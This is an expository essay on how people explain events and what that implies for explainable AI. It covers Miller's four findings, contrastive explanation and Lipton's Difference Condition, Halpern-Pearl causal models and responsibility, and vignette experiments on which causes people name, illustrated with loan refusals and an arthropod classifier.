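# How people explain events to each other, and what that implies for explainable AI

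## What explaining an event means, and why AI researchers turned to the social sciences

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Banks use AI systems to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to support diagnosis. Many of these systems learn their behaviour from data, and the engineers who trained them often cannot tell why they produced a particular output. XAI researchers develop methods to provide some explanation.

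In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers built expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. Some, such as the medical program MYCIN, could list the rules behind a conclusion. That work slowed, and interest in explanation returned in the 2010s with systems that have no such rules to list.

The study of how people explain events to each other is separate from explainable AI (XAI) and much older. Philosophers have long asked what an explanation is, and psychologists have spent more than fifty years studying how people trace behaviour to its causes. Since 2017, researchers led by Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, have argued that XAI should build on these findings. Judging that proposal requires being clear about what "explanation" means, because the word covers several things and a system can get one right and another wrong.

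### Reasoning, statement and exchange

In *The Instrumental Value of Explanations*, Lombrozo (2011) distinguishes the process of explaining from the explanations it produces. In his review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) divides that process into the reasoning that identifies and selects causes and the social exchange that communicates them.

An investigator looking for the cause of a forest fire works back from the burnt ground to what could have started it, compares the candidates and settles on lightning. Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. The investigator accepts a hypothesis because it would account for the facts better than the alternatives. The product is a statement, "lightning started the fire", which answers a why-question. The exchange happens when the investigator (the explainer) tells this to a landowner (the explainee),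 who already knows some things about the fire and wants to know others.

Explaining something can help people learn even when nobody explains it to them. Lombrozo describes an experiment in which people studied eight robots from two made-up categories. An obvious feature sorted the robots with 75 per cent accuracy, and a subtler one sorted them all correctly. Participants asked to explain why each robot belonged to its category found the subtler rule more often than those who described the robots, thought aloud or studied as they liked. The benefit came from doing the explaining, so an AI system that gives people a finished explanation may not reproduce it.

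A true statement can also fail to tell people what they wanted to know. If the landowner asked why this year's fire crossed the road when last year's did not, "lightning" is correct but doesn't help. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, therefore studies the question and the answer together, since the same words can ask for different information. *A New Dialectical Theory of Explanation*, which draws partly on the old expert systems, goes further and defines a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding from the person who answers to the person who asked. By that definition, nobody can judge whether an explanation has succeeded from the statement alone.

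### Attribution, explanation and justification

Causal attribution means working out what caused an event, before deciding what to tell anyone. It identifies far more causes than an explanation needs. *The structure and function of explanations* (Lombrozo, 2006) gives the example of a forest fire that needed both lightning and oxygen, where the lightning explains the fire but the oxygen does not. *Causal Explanation* (Lombrozo and Vasilyeva) gives the more extreme example of citing the big bang to explain today's inflation rate.

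Miller concludes that an AI system that extracts and displays a chain of causes has performed attribution, but the user still has to turn those causes into an explanation, which he thinks most lay users could not do. He also thinks attribution is in many cases the easiest part of the problem, because the underlying models make the causes accessible. That is fair for a program that follows written rules, but it looks much too optimistic for large learned models. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) cite results, some from their own group, according to which popular explanation algorithms reveal little about how a complex model behaves.

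Psychologists also use "attribution" to mean ascribing a lasting trait to someone, which Hilton insists is different from explaining an event. Suppose Paul helps Linda today. Paul helps almost everyone, and almost everyone helps Linda, but Paul has hardly ever helped her before. Paul is evidently helpful, but that does not explain why he helped Linda today, because he was just as helpful on the days when he didn't help her. The explanation must be something about the occasion. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in XAI between global explanations, which cover a system's behaviour as a whole, and local ones, which cover a single output. A bank's model may weigh income heavily in general and still have refused a particular applicant for some other reason.

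Tajouri and colleagues distinguish explanations, which describe how a decision came about, from justifications, which give reasons meant to make it acceptable. If a bank refuses someone a loan, the explanation might be that two recent defaults pushed the applicant's score over the bank's limit. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to argue that past defaults are a fair ground for refusing people credit. A bank can accurately explain a decision that can't be justified, or justify a decision with good reasons that played no part in it.

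Miller accepts the distinction but writes that when an explanation is meant to win trust, persuading people that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause. In that case, he writes, a less likely but more convincing explanation might be better. An applicant who wants to know why her application failed would have good reason to object, so it matters whether an explanation serves the explainer's goals or the explainee's.

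### What XAI methods produce

Most XAI output takes one of four forms, and credit scoring can illustrate them all.

Feature attribution methods score how much each input feature contributed to an output. (This is "attribution" in yet another sense, though a related one.) The best known, SHAP, starts from the model's average output and divides the gap between that average and the present output among the features. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, a model estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay, and the bank refuses anyone above a set threshold. The average is 0.4. This applicant's low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3, and a stable job takes off 0.1:

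0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8

The result exceeds the threshold, and the bank refuses the loan.

Other methods build a simpler stand-in model. LIME makes small changes to the applicant's data, runs the original model on each altered copy, and fits a simple formula to the results. One such formula, from Tajouri and colleagues, is 0.7 × recent defaults − 0.3 × income + 0.2 × age. The formula is easy to read, but it describes the stand-in and approximates the original model only for applicants similar to this one.

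A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using such explanations for automated decisions. In one example, a lender turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000, who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The paper suggests offering several such changes, since the smallest one is not always the most useful.

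The newest form of explanation is text written by a language model. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, show one credit prediction as a row of SHAP scores, as a list in sentences, and as a connected story. In the story, the model "starts by looking at" the requested 3,632 euros, which count against the applicant, then considers her age of 22 and then her rented home, which both count in her favour. But SHAP scores are terms in a sum and have no order, so the sequence of steps comes only from the storytelling. Cedro and Martens also warn that language models writing such texts are prone to hallucinate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cautions more generally that many plausible stories will fit any behaviour after the fact. A text that reads well may therefore lack faithfulness, the degree to which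 an explanation matches what caused the system's output.

Even an accurate output can mislead the person who receives it. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her application and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34, assuming that the advice will still hold then and that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good. Either assumption could be wrong. With some common types of model, raising the same feature further can turn an approval back into a refusal. The bank's advice was correct for a 32-year-old with $14,000, but she took it, as most people would, for a general rule.

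### Miller's arthropod classifier

Miller's own running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods for entomologists. It is highly accurate, and it works from a few physical features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

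An explanation program, ExplAgent, answers questions about the classifier. A user asks why image J is labelled "spider" instead of "beetle". ExplAgent replies that the animal has eight legs, as spiders do, whereas beetles have six. The user asks how it arrived at eight, and it highlights the counted legs in the image. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it cites its training data, in which almost all the eight-legged animals were labelled "spider". The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too. ExplAgent answers that it is only meant to classify arthropods.

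Spiders and beetles differ in four of the table's five features, but the opening reply mentions only one. Bees and flies both have six legs, so someone who asked why a picture shows a bee rather than a fly would need to hear about the stinger or the wings instead. The later questions move from the animal's form to how the program measured it, then to the training data and finally to the program's purpose. An answer about the wrong one of these would not answer the question. Miller adds that such a program would have to keep track of what it has already told the user.

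He calls the dialogue idealised. One important simplification is that the program actually counts legs. A classifier trained on photographs might instead rely on the webs in the background, and its user would have no easy way to find out. The example is about choosing and conveying causes that somebody already knows, and it leaves aside how to find them.

### The 2017 charge and the four findings

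In 2016 DARPA, the American military research agency, called for research on AI systems that people could understand and trust, and the abbreviation XAI has been in wide use since. A year later, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued in a workshop paper, *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves. The subtitle comes from the software designer Alan Cooper, who had complained that programmers in charge of design make software for themselves. The paper argued that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would help someone who does not understand it. A quick scan of the workshop's reading list supported the criticism, since few of the papers drew on social science. The paper opened with a line from Hilton, "Someone explains something to someone," and in their view AI researchers had given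 too little thought to the person receiving the explanation.

Miller and colleagues also acknowledged an exception. The inventors of LIME had not built on the social sciences, but had learned from a series of experiments with people how users in their field judge explanations. Researchers can therefore avoid designing for themselves in at least two ways, by reading psychology or by running experiments of this kind. Miller and colleagues recommended psychology as the sounder starting point for researchers who cannot run the experiments.

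Miller did this reading for his review, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in its final form in February 2019. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and presented a smaller number, chosen because they were current and relevant. He covered only everyday explanations of particular events, leaving out scientific explanation in general and explanations that cite no causes. He drew four findings from this material.

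Explanations are contrastive. Miller holds that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else. The event that happened is the fact, and the alternative is the foil, which the questioner often leaves unspoken. In an example from Miller and colleagues, Mr Jones opened a window because he was hot. That answers someone who expected the window to stay shut. It does not explain why he left the air conditioner off, since being hot is a reason to use either, or why Ms Smith, who sat nearer, did not get up. A contrastive explanation cites what made the difference between fact and foil, a requirement that the philosopher Peter Lipton made precise in his Difference Condition. The foil and the £45,000 income in the loan example are easy to confuse because both are called "counterfactuals", but the foil is an alternative outcome and the income is an alternative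 input.

People rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They are good at selecting one or two causes from a very large number as the explanation, and Miller says that biases influence this selection.

Probabilities matter less than causes. He words this claim cautiously ("probabilities probably don't matter"). He argues that the most likely explanation is not always the best one for the person who asked, though he does not mean that truth is unimportant. He also argues that a statistical generalisation leaves people dissatisfied unless it comes with a cause for the generalisation. On this view, ExplAgent's remark about its training data would be a weak answer to anyone who wanted to know why spiders have eight legs.

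Explanations are social. They transfer knowledge within an interaction, and the explainer adapts them to what he or she thinks the explainee already believes. The interaction does not have to use words. For example, the explainer can show a picture with the legs marked.

All four claims are about people, and they rest on one author's selective reading, which is a reason to examine the studies behind them. Those studies differ a great deal in kind and strength. Recommending that AI systems explain in the same way requires a further premise. Miller takes it from Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, who argue that people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. Experiments are needed to test whether people do expect this. Even if they do, Miller himself describes the way people select explanations as biased, so AI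 systems that copy it may give explanations that are easier to accept but no more accurate.

The findings still spread quickly, usually as a list of three. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) wrote that why-questions about a model call for explanations that are contrastive, selective and socially interactive. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) turns the same three into a specification for software that compares two robot plans. The software should narrate only the differences between the plans, and do so in less time. Neither list includes the point about probabilities. Sociability has proved hard for a program to measure. Cedro and Martens describe one method that grades explanations written by language models and scores their sociability by counting greetings such as "hello".

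## Philosophical arguments and formal models: cause, contrast and relevance

The claim that explanations are contrastive comes from philosophy, and most of the arguments for it date from the 1980s. Computer scientists later wrote definitions of "cause" and "explanation" exact enough for a program to apply.

### The foil in a why-question

*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) traces the idea to the philosopher Alan Garfinkel and his story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed at all, which is presumably what the journalist wanted to know.

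Bas van Fraassen generalized the idea in 1980. In his account, a person who asks why P happened has in mind a set of alternatives that includes P, called the contrast class, and assumes that only P is true. The answer must be true and relevant. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen never said what makes an answer relevant, so anything could explain anything if relevance were defined conveniently.

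Germund Hesslow used contrast to decide which causes are relevant. Suppose a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen, dry hay and the absence of sprinklers. Hesslow compares the barn with other barns and asks, for each cause, whether the other barns would have burned if they had had it too, and whether this barn would have survived without it. The cigarette passes both tests. Oxygen fails the first, since the other barns have oxygen and are still standing. The result depends on which barns are used for comparison. If they were barns with sprinklers where someone had also dropped a cigarette, the missing sprinklers, rather than the cigarette, would explain the fire.

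Miller builds on Peter Lipton's Difference Condition (1990). Lipton wrote that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q". That means naming a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening.

David Lewis had proposed a similar test in 1986. He asked why he had visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, and answered that Monash University in Melbourne had invited him. That invitation would presumably have played no part in a visit to Oxford. If Oxford had invited him as well, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test for the same reason, but it would fail Lipton's because it would now have a counterpart. Lipton's verdict seems right, since being invited to both places does not explain why Lewis chose Melbourne.

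The Difference Condition allows a much shorter explanation of the arthropod classifier's output. To explain why the program calls an image a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. Having six legs is one of the causes of the label "beetle", and the counterpart for "spider", having eight, is absent. The explainer does not have to mention eyes, wings or stingers, or even know about them. However, any of the four features in which beetles and spiders differ would satisfy the condition equally well. The condition rules out only the stinger, which neither animal has.

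### Questions without an obvious foil

People often ask "Why P?" without naming a foil. A program could read this as "Why P rather than not P?", but in his review Miller reports Lipton's argument that answering that question requires giving all the causes of P. In the classifier example, changing any one of the beetle's five features would stop the program from outputting "beetle". An explanation of why it chose "beetle" rather than "not beetle" must therefore list all five, including the missing stinger, so this foil does not shorten the list.

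A designer therefore has to find out what the foil is. Miller suggests asking the user, or inferring the foil from what would normally have happened or from the user's gaze and gestures. According to Lipton, a contrastive question only makes sense if fact and foil have largely the same history, so a likely foil is one that resembles the fact.

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that contrast adds nothing, because "Why P rather than Q?" is an ordinary why-question about a longer fact, "P and not Q". Lipton replied that explaining "P and not Q" is harder than explaining "P rather than Q", because it requires a full explanation of P and another of not-Q. An example from Miller supports Lipton. Someone who knows only that the animal in a picture has four wings can explain why a program output "bee" rather than "fly", since flies have two wings, but can't fully explain why it output "bee", which also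 depends on the animal's other features.

Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber made a different objection in 2002. They accept contrastive questions but deny that all why-questions are contrastive. They distinguish four types, which the classifier can illustrate:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why does the program call image J a beetle? |
| P-contrast (between properties) | Why does it call J a beetle rather than a spider? |
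| O-contrast (between objects) | Why does it call J a beetle, while it calls K a spider? |
| T-contrast (between times) | Why does it call J a beetle today, when it called J a fly last month? |

According to Van Bouwel and Weber, people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and plain-fact questions when they are curious about how a fact fits into the world. Answering a plain-fact question requires an unbroken causal chain through time.

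Most of the researchers Miller reviews would reply that a plain question does have a foil, which the asker leaves unspoken and listeners infer from wording and tone. That is surely right for many questions, but it is hard to see how anyone could show it for all of them. If the only foil is "not P", the claim that all explanation is contrastive is true but empty, because the answer is then much the same full account that Van Bouwel and Weber ask for. Their remark about surprise and curiosity is more useful to a designer. An entomologist who expected "spider" needs the leg count, while a new colleague who wants to know how the program recognises beetles needs the whole row of the table. Miller's claim that people request only contrastive explanations is stronger than these arguments support.

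Even when the foil is settled, a why-question can have different kinds of answer. Aristotle distinguished four, and Miller illustrates them with the question of why a pen contains ink: it is made of something that keeps the ink in, it is a pen and pens contain ink, somebody filled it, and pens are for writing. The last three answers correspond to category, mechanism and purpose, and the short dialogue with ExplAgent required all three. Daniel Dennett distinguishes only two kinds of why-question, "how come?" and "what for?" Planets are round because of physics and not for any purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to roll. A program that stores only one kind of answer will give some of its users the wrong kind.

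### Structural causal models

All these philosophers assume that someone can tell what the causes were. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) defines what a cause is, and most later formal work on explanation in AI starts from that definition or revises it.

They describe a situation with a structural causal model. Factors outside the model fix the values of its exogenous variables, and a function computes the value of each endogenous variable from other variables. In Miller's version of the arthropod classifier, the exogenous variable is the kind of animal in the picture. It determines five endogenous variables (legs, stinger, eyes, compound eyes and wings), and a sixth, the output, is a function of those five. If their values match a row of the table, the output is the animal in that row, such as "bee". Otherwise, the output is "unknown".

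To see what the program would output if the bee had eight legs, we replace the function for legs with the constant 8 and recompute with the other functions unchanged. The output is "unknown". Miller stresses that this describes the program, not nature. Having eight legs helps cause the program to classify an animal as a spider, but it doesn't cause the animal to be a spider, because its genes are responsible for both.

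Halpern has since revised the definition. In the version that Miller uses, from 2015, an event X = x is an actual cause of an event φ under three conditions:

- **AC1.** Both X = x and φ actually happened.
- **AC2.** Some other value x′ of X would have prevented φ, possibly while certain other variables W stay at the values w that they actually had. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** X = x is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

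The bee's six legs are an actual cause of "bee", and so is each of its other four features.

The clause in AC2 about holding variables fixed deals with backup causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so her throw fails the simple test of whether the bottle would otherwise have stayed whole. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. No choice of variables to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause.

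This works only if the model has separate variables for whose rock hit the bottle. In a cruder model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, the 2015 definition treats the two throws as a single joint cause, while the original definition treats each throw as a cause. A program can test for causes using either definition, but the result depends on which variables the designer included.

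### Explaining to someone who lacks a fact

In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl define an explanation as information that a particular person needs in order to identify a cause. They represent what the person knows by the set of situations that he or she considers possible. X = x explains φ to this person if four conditions hold:

- **EX1.** The person already accepts that φ happened.
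- **EX2.** X = x would be a cause of φ in every situation the person considers possible in which X = x is true. (Here the cause need not be minimal.)
- **EX3.** No part of X = x would do the job alone.
- **EX4.** The person does not yet know whether X = x is true.

Suppose the classifier returns "unknown" for a spider that has lost a leg. A user can see that the animal matches the spider's row in every other respect, but she has not counted its legs. "It has seven legs" explains the output to her, but not to a colleague who has already counted them.

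That user knows how the program works, which is rarely true of people who use AI systems. Halpern and Pearl give a more general definition for people who are also unsure of the model. Under this definition, an explanation combines a statement about how the system works with a fact about the case. Someone who knows nothing about the classifier could be shown the spider's row of the table and told that the animal has eight legs. A designer can use the definition to make a program check whether an explanation tells users something they don't know, provided the program has a record of what they know.

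### Adding the foil

Miller's extension replaces the single event with a fact and a foil, and the single cause with a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. The first half must be at least part of a cause of the fact, and the second must be at least part of what would have caused the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. The two halves must not share any values, which is Lipton's Difference Condition, and the pair must be as large as these conditions permit. For "bee rather than fly", this gives two pairs, ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨4 wings, 2 wings⟩.

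Miller proves that changing all the pairs together would turn the fact into the foil. Changing one pair is generally not enough. "It has six legs" is a correct answer to "why a beetle rather than a spider?", but a beetle with eight legs matches no row of the table, so the program would call it "unknown". To get "spider", the number of eyes, the compound eyes and the wings would have to change as well. Similarly, a contrastive explanation could correctly give a loan applicant one difference between her and the people whose loans the bank approved, but she could remove that difference and still be refused. She needs the complete set of differences to know what to change.

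Miller also separates two kinds of contrastive question. In "Why P rather than Q?", the foil Q is hypothetical. In "Why P this time but Q last time?", both events happened, and the explanation compares two real cases. The second kind covers the O- and T-contrasts of Van Bouwel and Weber, and is simpler to define because nobody has to construct a hypothetical case. Miller knew of no work in XAI on such questions, although in one study of an intensive care unit some clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. If engineers have updated the program between the two cases, the explanation can cite the changed function as well as the changed inputs.

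As in Halpern and Pearl's definition, the explanation leaves out what the user already knows. This has an odd result in one of Miller's examples, adapted here from a planning program to a robot that unlocks a door before opening it. Suppose a user knows the robot's goal, its actions and its rules, but not whether the door was locked, and asks why the robot unlocked the door rather than opening it. Under Miller's definition this question has no explanation, because the user could have worked out that the door was locked. The definition assumes that people see everything that follows from what they know, but a real user might well have missed that the door was locked and be glad to be told.

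### Degrees of responsibility

An event either is an actual cause or is not, so the definition gives a program no way to rank the causes it finds. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduced degrees. The responsibility of an event for an outcome is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this event alone. An event that is not a cause has responsibility 0.

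If the winner of an election with eleven voters gets all eleven votes, no single voter could have changed the result. If five of the others had voted for the opponent, the count would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. So N = 5, and each voter's responsibility for the victory is 1/6. If the actual count is 6–5, no other vote has to change, so N = 0 and each of the six who voted for the winner has responsibility 1. The five who voted for the loser have responsibility 0.

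The measure would be useful to a loan applicant. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a low income and anyone with recent defaults. If an applicant has both, each has responsibility 1/2 for the refusal, and she can see that fixing only one will not be enough. Chockler and Halpern note that engineers could use the measure to find components that lack a backup, because a component with responsibility 1 for an outcome has none.

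The degree of responsibility depends on which cases the model allows. In the detailed model of the rock-throwing, Suzy's responsibility is 1 if the model allows a case in which Billy throws and misses. If the modeller rules that out because Billy never misses, her responsibility is 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a vote in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the model allows the large voter to split the 1,000 votes evenly, the small voter has responsibility 1/2, because one change is enough to make the single vote decisive. The formula counts changes without weighting them by size or likelihood.

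Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which one. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. Chockler and Halpern do not offer this as a theory of moral blame, which would also have to consider the person's intentions and alternatives.

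### Explanation as help for a listener

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) model a conversation and count an explanation as good if it helps the listener achieve their goals, instead of setting conditions that an explanation has to meet. They start from the idea, proposed by the philosopher James Woodward and others, that explanations equip people to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. They combine this with a mathematical version of Paul Grice's ideas about cooperative conversation.

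The listener, Bob, knows that something happened and asks why. He considers several causal situations possible and gives each a probability. The speaker, Alice, knows which one is real. If she answers "because X", this means that X was an actual cause, and a literal-minded listener strikes out every situation in which that is false. Alice anticipates this and picks the answer that will lead him to the most rewarding action, after subtracting the cost of saying and understanding it. A more sophisticated listener also asks himself why she chose this answer over the others. The quality of an explanation is then a difference:

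goodness = expected reward after the explanation − expected reward without it

In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether such fires need thatch, drought, both, or either one, and he considers these four possibilities equally likely. His own roof is thatched, and he is wondering whether to replace it. Replacing it scores 0 in every case. Keeping it scores +1 if only drought matters and −1 otherwise. The fire in fact needed both thatch and drought, so "because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are both true. Each rules out one of the four possibilities, but only the first rules out the possibility in which he should keep his roof.

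In the model, Bob is more likely to choose the better option but doesn't always do so. With his rationality parameter set to 1, a literal-minded Bob replaces the roof with probability 0.73 after hearing about the thatch, 0.58 after hearing about the drought, and 0.62 after hearing nothing. The true answer about the drought therefore leaves him slightly worse off than hearing nothing. A Bob who never made mistakes would replace the roof in all three cases, so the better explanation has an advantage here only because he can make mistakes.

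Alice often won't know what Bob is planning, so Harding and colleagues use a "manipulation game" in place of his actual plans. Bob chooses one variable to change, and his score is the probability, across all possible circumstances, that changing it would change the outcome. Suppose that one house in ten has a thatched roof and that there is a drought 60 per cent of the time. If a fire requires both, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought (0.6), while changing whether there is a drought makes a difference only if the roof is thatched (0.1). Alice should therefore mention the thatch, the less common cause. If either is enough for a fire, the scores are 0.4 for the roof and 0.9 for the drought, so she should mention the drought, the more common cause. Experiments on which causes people name have found the same reversal.

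Other familiar virtues come out of the model in the same way. Short explanations tend to be better because long ones cost more to say and understand. New information tends to be better because it changes what the listener does. Since these are only tendencies, the model also allows exceptions, which Harding and colleagues use against Halpern and Pearl:

- Two roommates have both been drinking Bob's milk. Naming one would explain why it is gone, but Bob wants to confront everyone responsible, so the longer answer is better. This goes against EX3.
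- Bob arrives late and finds Charlie cross. He knows that his lateness is one reason, but he wonders whether the birthday he forgot is another. "Because you were late" tells him nothing new if he takes it literally. He can still infer that the birthday was not a reason, or Alice would have mentioned it. This goes against EX4.
- Suppose that in the case of the burnt house only thatch matters. "Because of the thatch" is plainly the right answer, yet EX2 excludes it, because Bob also considers it possible that only drought matters.

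The objection to EX2 is weaker than the other two because it applies only to the simple definition. Under the general definition, Alice could add that thatched roofs cause fires, and EX2 would then apply only to situations in which that is true.

The main lesson for designers is that the quality of an explanation depends on what the user will do with it, so the same loan refusal may call for one explanation to the applicant and another to an auditor. But Harding and colleagues chose the rewards in most of their examples to fit the virtue in question, so these examples show that a virtue can arise from usefulness, not that it always does. They had less freedom to choose the rewards in the manipulation game, which makes its result about unusual causes more convincing. They also assume that the speaker knows the true causes and has no aims of her own, which may not be true of a bank defending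 a refusal.

### What the models cost to compute

Checking whether something is an actual cause means searching through combinations of variables to change or hold fixed. For a classifier with five features this takes no time. In general the problem is at least NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The exact difficulty depends on the version of the definition. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, found that a small repair to the original definition made the problem harder. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) compared the versions on fault trees, diagrams of how the failures of single components combine into the failure of a whole system. The table shows the results for models in which every variable has two values:

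| Version | Models in general | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|
| Original | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Updated | D₂ᴾ-complete (a harder class) | NP-complete |
| Modified (2015) | NP-complete for a single event | polynomial time |

The version Miller uses therefore takes little computation for at least one kind of system engineers care about, but more when the candidate cause combines several events.

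Calculating a degree of responsibility takes more computation than deciding whether something is a cause, because the program has to find the smallest number of changes. Chockler and Halpern show that it can find this number by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes few steps, but each step requires solving a computationally hard problem. Miller's contrastive definition includes tests for causes of both the fact and the foil, so a general program would have to run those too, and a foil that shortens the explanation doesn't necessarily shorten the search for it. In the model of Harding and colleagues, an exact calculation for the manipulation game adds up results over every combination of circumstances, and twenty independent yes-or-no factors give more than a million combinations.

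Finding causes can take a lot of computation, and image classifiers have many inputs. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) proves that checking a proposed explanation takes polynomial time if it consists of a single variable, but is co-NP-complete (about as hard as NP-complete) if it may contain several. This excludes the time needed to run the classifier. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) concludes that practical systems will have to approximate, since the search is already computationally demanding in fairly small models. An approximate search can miss a cause or report a false one, and the user will not notice the error.

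### What theory cannot settle

Researchers test these definitions mainly on short invented stories, and revise them when they give the wrong result. Halpern and Pearl changed theirs after such a counterexample. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern then argued that structural equations alone could not match most people's intuitions, and added a theory of what normally happens. When he modified the definition again, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), he wrote that he knew "no way to argue convincingly that a definition is the 'right' one". He thought one could at best show that a definition is useful. Miller concedes the same about contrastive causes.

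The intuitions behind the stories are mostly those of the philosophers and computer scientists who wrote them. Experiments are needed to find out whether most people share these intuitions, and tests with users to find out whether explanations based on them help people understand a system or notice its mistakes.

The models also require variables to be defined in advance. A real image classifier has no ready-made variable for the number of legs. Its inputs are pixels, and two photographs may differ in almost all of them, so the Difference Condition alone would return a useless list of pixel differences.

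## Experiments on which cause people name

Lipton's condition does not determine which of the four differences between a beetle and a spider to mention. People usually make such choices without noticing. Since the 1980s psychologists have studied how people choose, mostly with vignettes, short invented stories in which several things contribute to an outcome. Participants read the story and say what caused the outcome, or what would have prevented it.

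### Unusual events

Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski argued in 1986 that people name whichever necessary condition is abnormal, an idea known as the abnormal conditions model. Miller's review illustrates it with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded soon after launch. The explosion required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but people name the seals because every shuttle flies through oxygen and few have faulty seals. Oxygen can also be the abnormal condition. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, imagine a setting where people regularly strike matches and nothing burns, except on the rare occasions when oxygen is present. In that case, they would expect people to be more willing to call oxygen a cause.

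The best-known data on unusual events come from Kahneman and Tversky's *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981). They told students about Mr Jones, a banker who stops at an amber light that he could easily have driven through. As he sets off again, a truck driven by a teenage boy on drugs charges into the crossing and kills him. In one version, Mr Jones had left the office at his regular time but taken an unusual route along the shore to enjoy the view. In the other, he had taken his regular route but left early to do chores for his wife. The students, just over sixty for each version, were told that his family and friends kept thinking "If only..." and had to finish the thought. The table shows how many students changed each part of the story first.

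| What the student changed | Unusual route | Unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 33 | 8 |
| Time of leaving | 2 | 16 |
| Stopping at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The boy's presence | 13 | 18 |
| Other | 3 | 1 |

Students were much more likely to change the route or the time when it had been unusual. Kahneman and Tversky compare changing an exception to the norm to going downhill in cross-country skiing, and changing the norm to an exception to going uphill, which is harder. But the unusual event was not always the one students changed most often. When Mr Jones left early, slightly more students changed his stopping at the light, or the boy's presence, than his time of leaving.

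None of the students wrote that Mr Jones would have lived if he had reached the crossing two or three seconds earlier. The meeting of the two vehicles at that moment was an extraordinary coincidence, so the students can't simply have removed the least probable condition. This is a difficulty for counterfactual explanations in XAI, which often change a number by whatever amount reverses the output. "You would have needed an income of £45,000" may be correct, but if £30,000 is an ordinary income, people would not readily think of that change themselves.

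Relatively few students removed the boy, although his driving is the natural cause to name. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was because the students were taking the family's side. They wrote another ending in which the boy, Tom, quarrels with his father, grabs the keys from the living room table and drives off. Of the students who completed "If only..." for Tom's relatives, 68 per cent removed him from the scene, most often by keeping the keys off the table. Only 28 per cent of those who completed it for Mr Jones's relatives mentioned Tom. In the same way, a refused loan applicant may think first of her own finances and not of the bank's threshold, although changing either could have got her the loan.

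### Actions that someone could have controlled

Control over an event can matter more than how unusual it is. In a 1991 study by Vittorio Girotto and colleagues, which Miller's review describes, Mr Bianchi comes home late from work and finds his wife unconscious, and she later dies. His decision to stop at a bar had delayed him, as had three events outside his control, such as heavy traffic. When imagining how things could have turned out differently, participants overwhelmingly mentally undid the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was normal for him. In a second experiment, participants were less ready to undo a stop that an asthma attack had forced on him.

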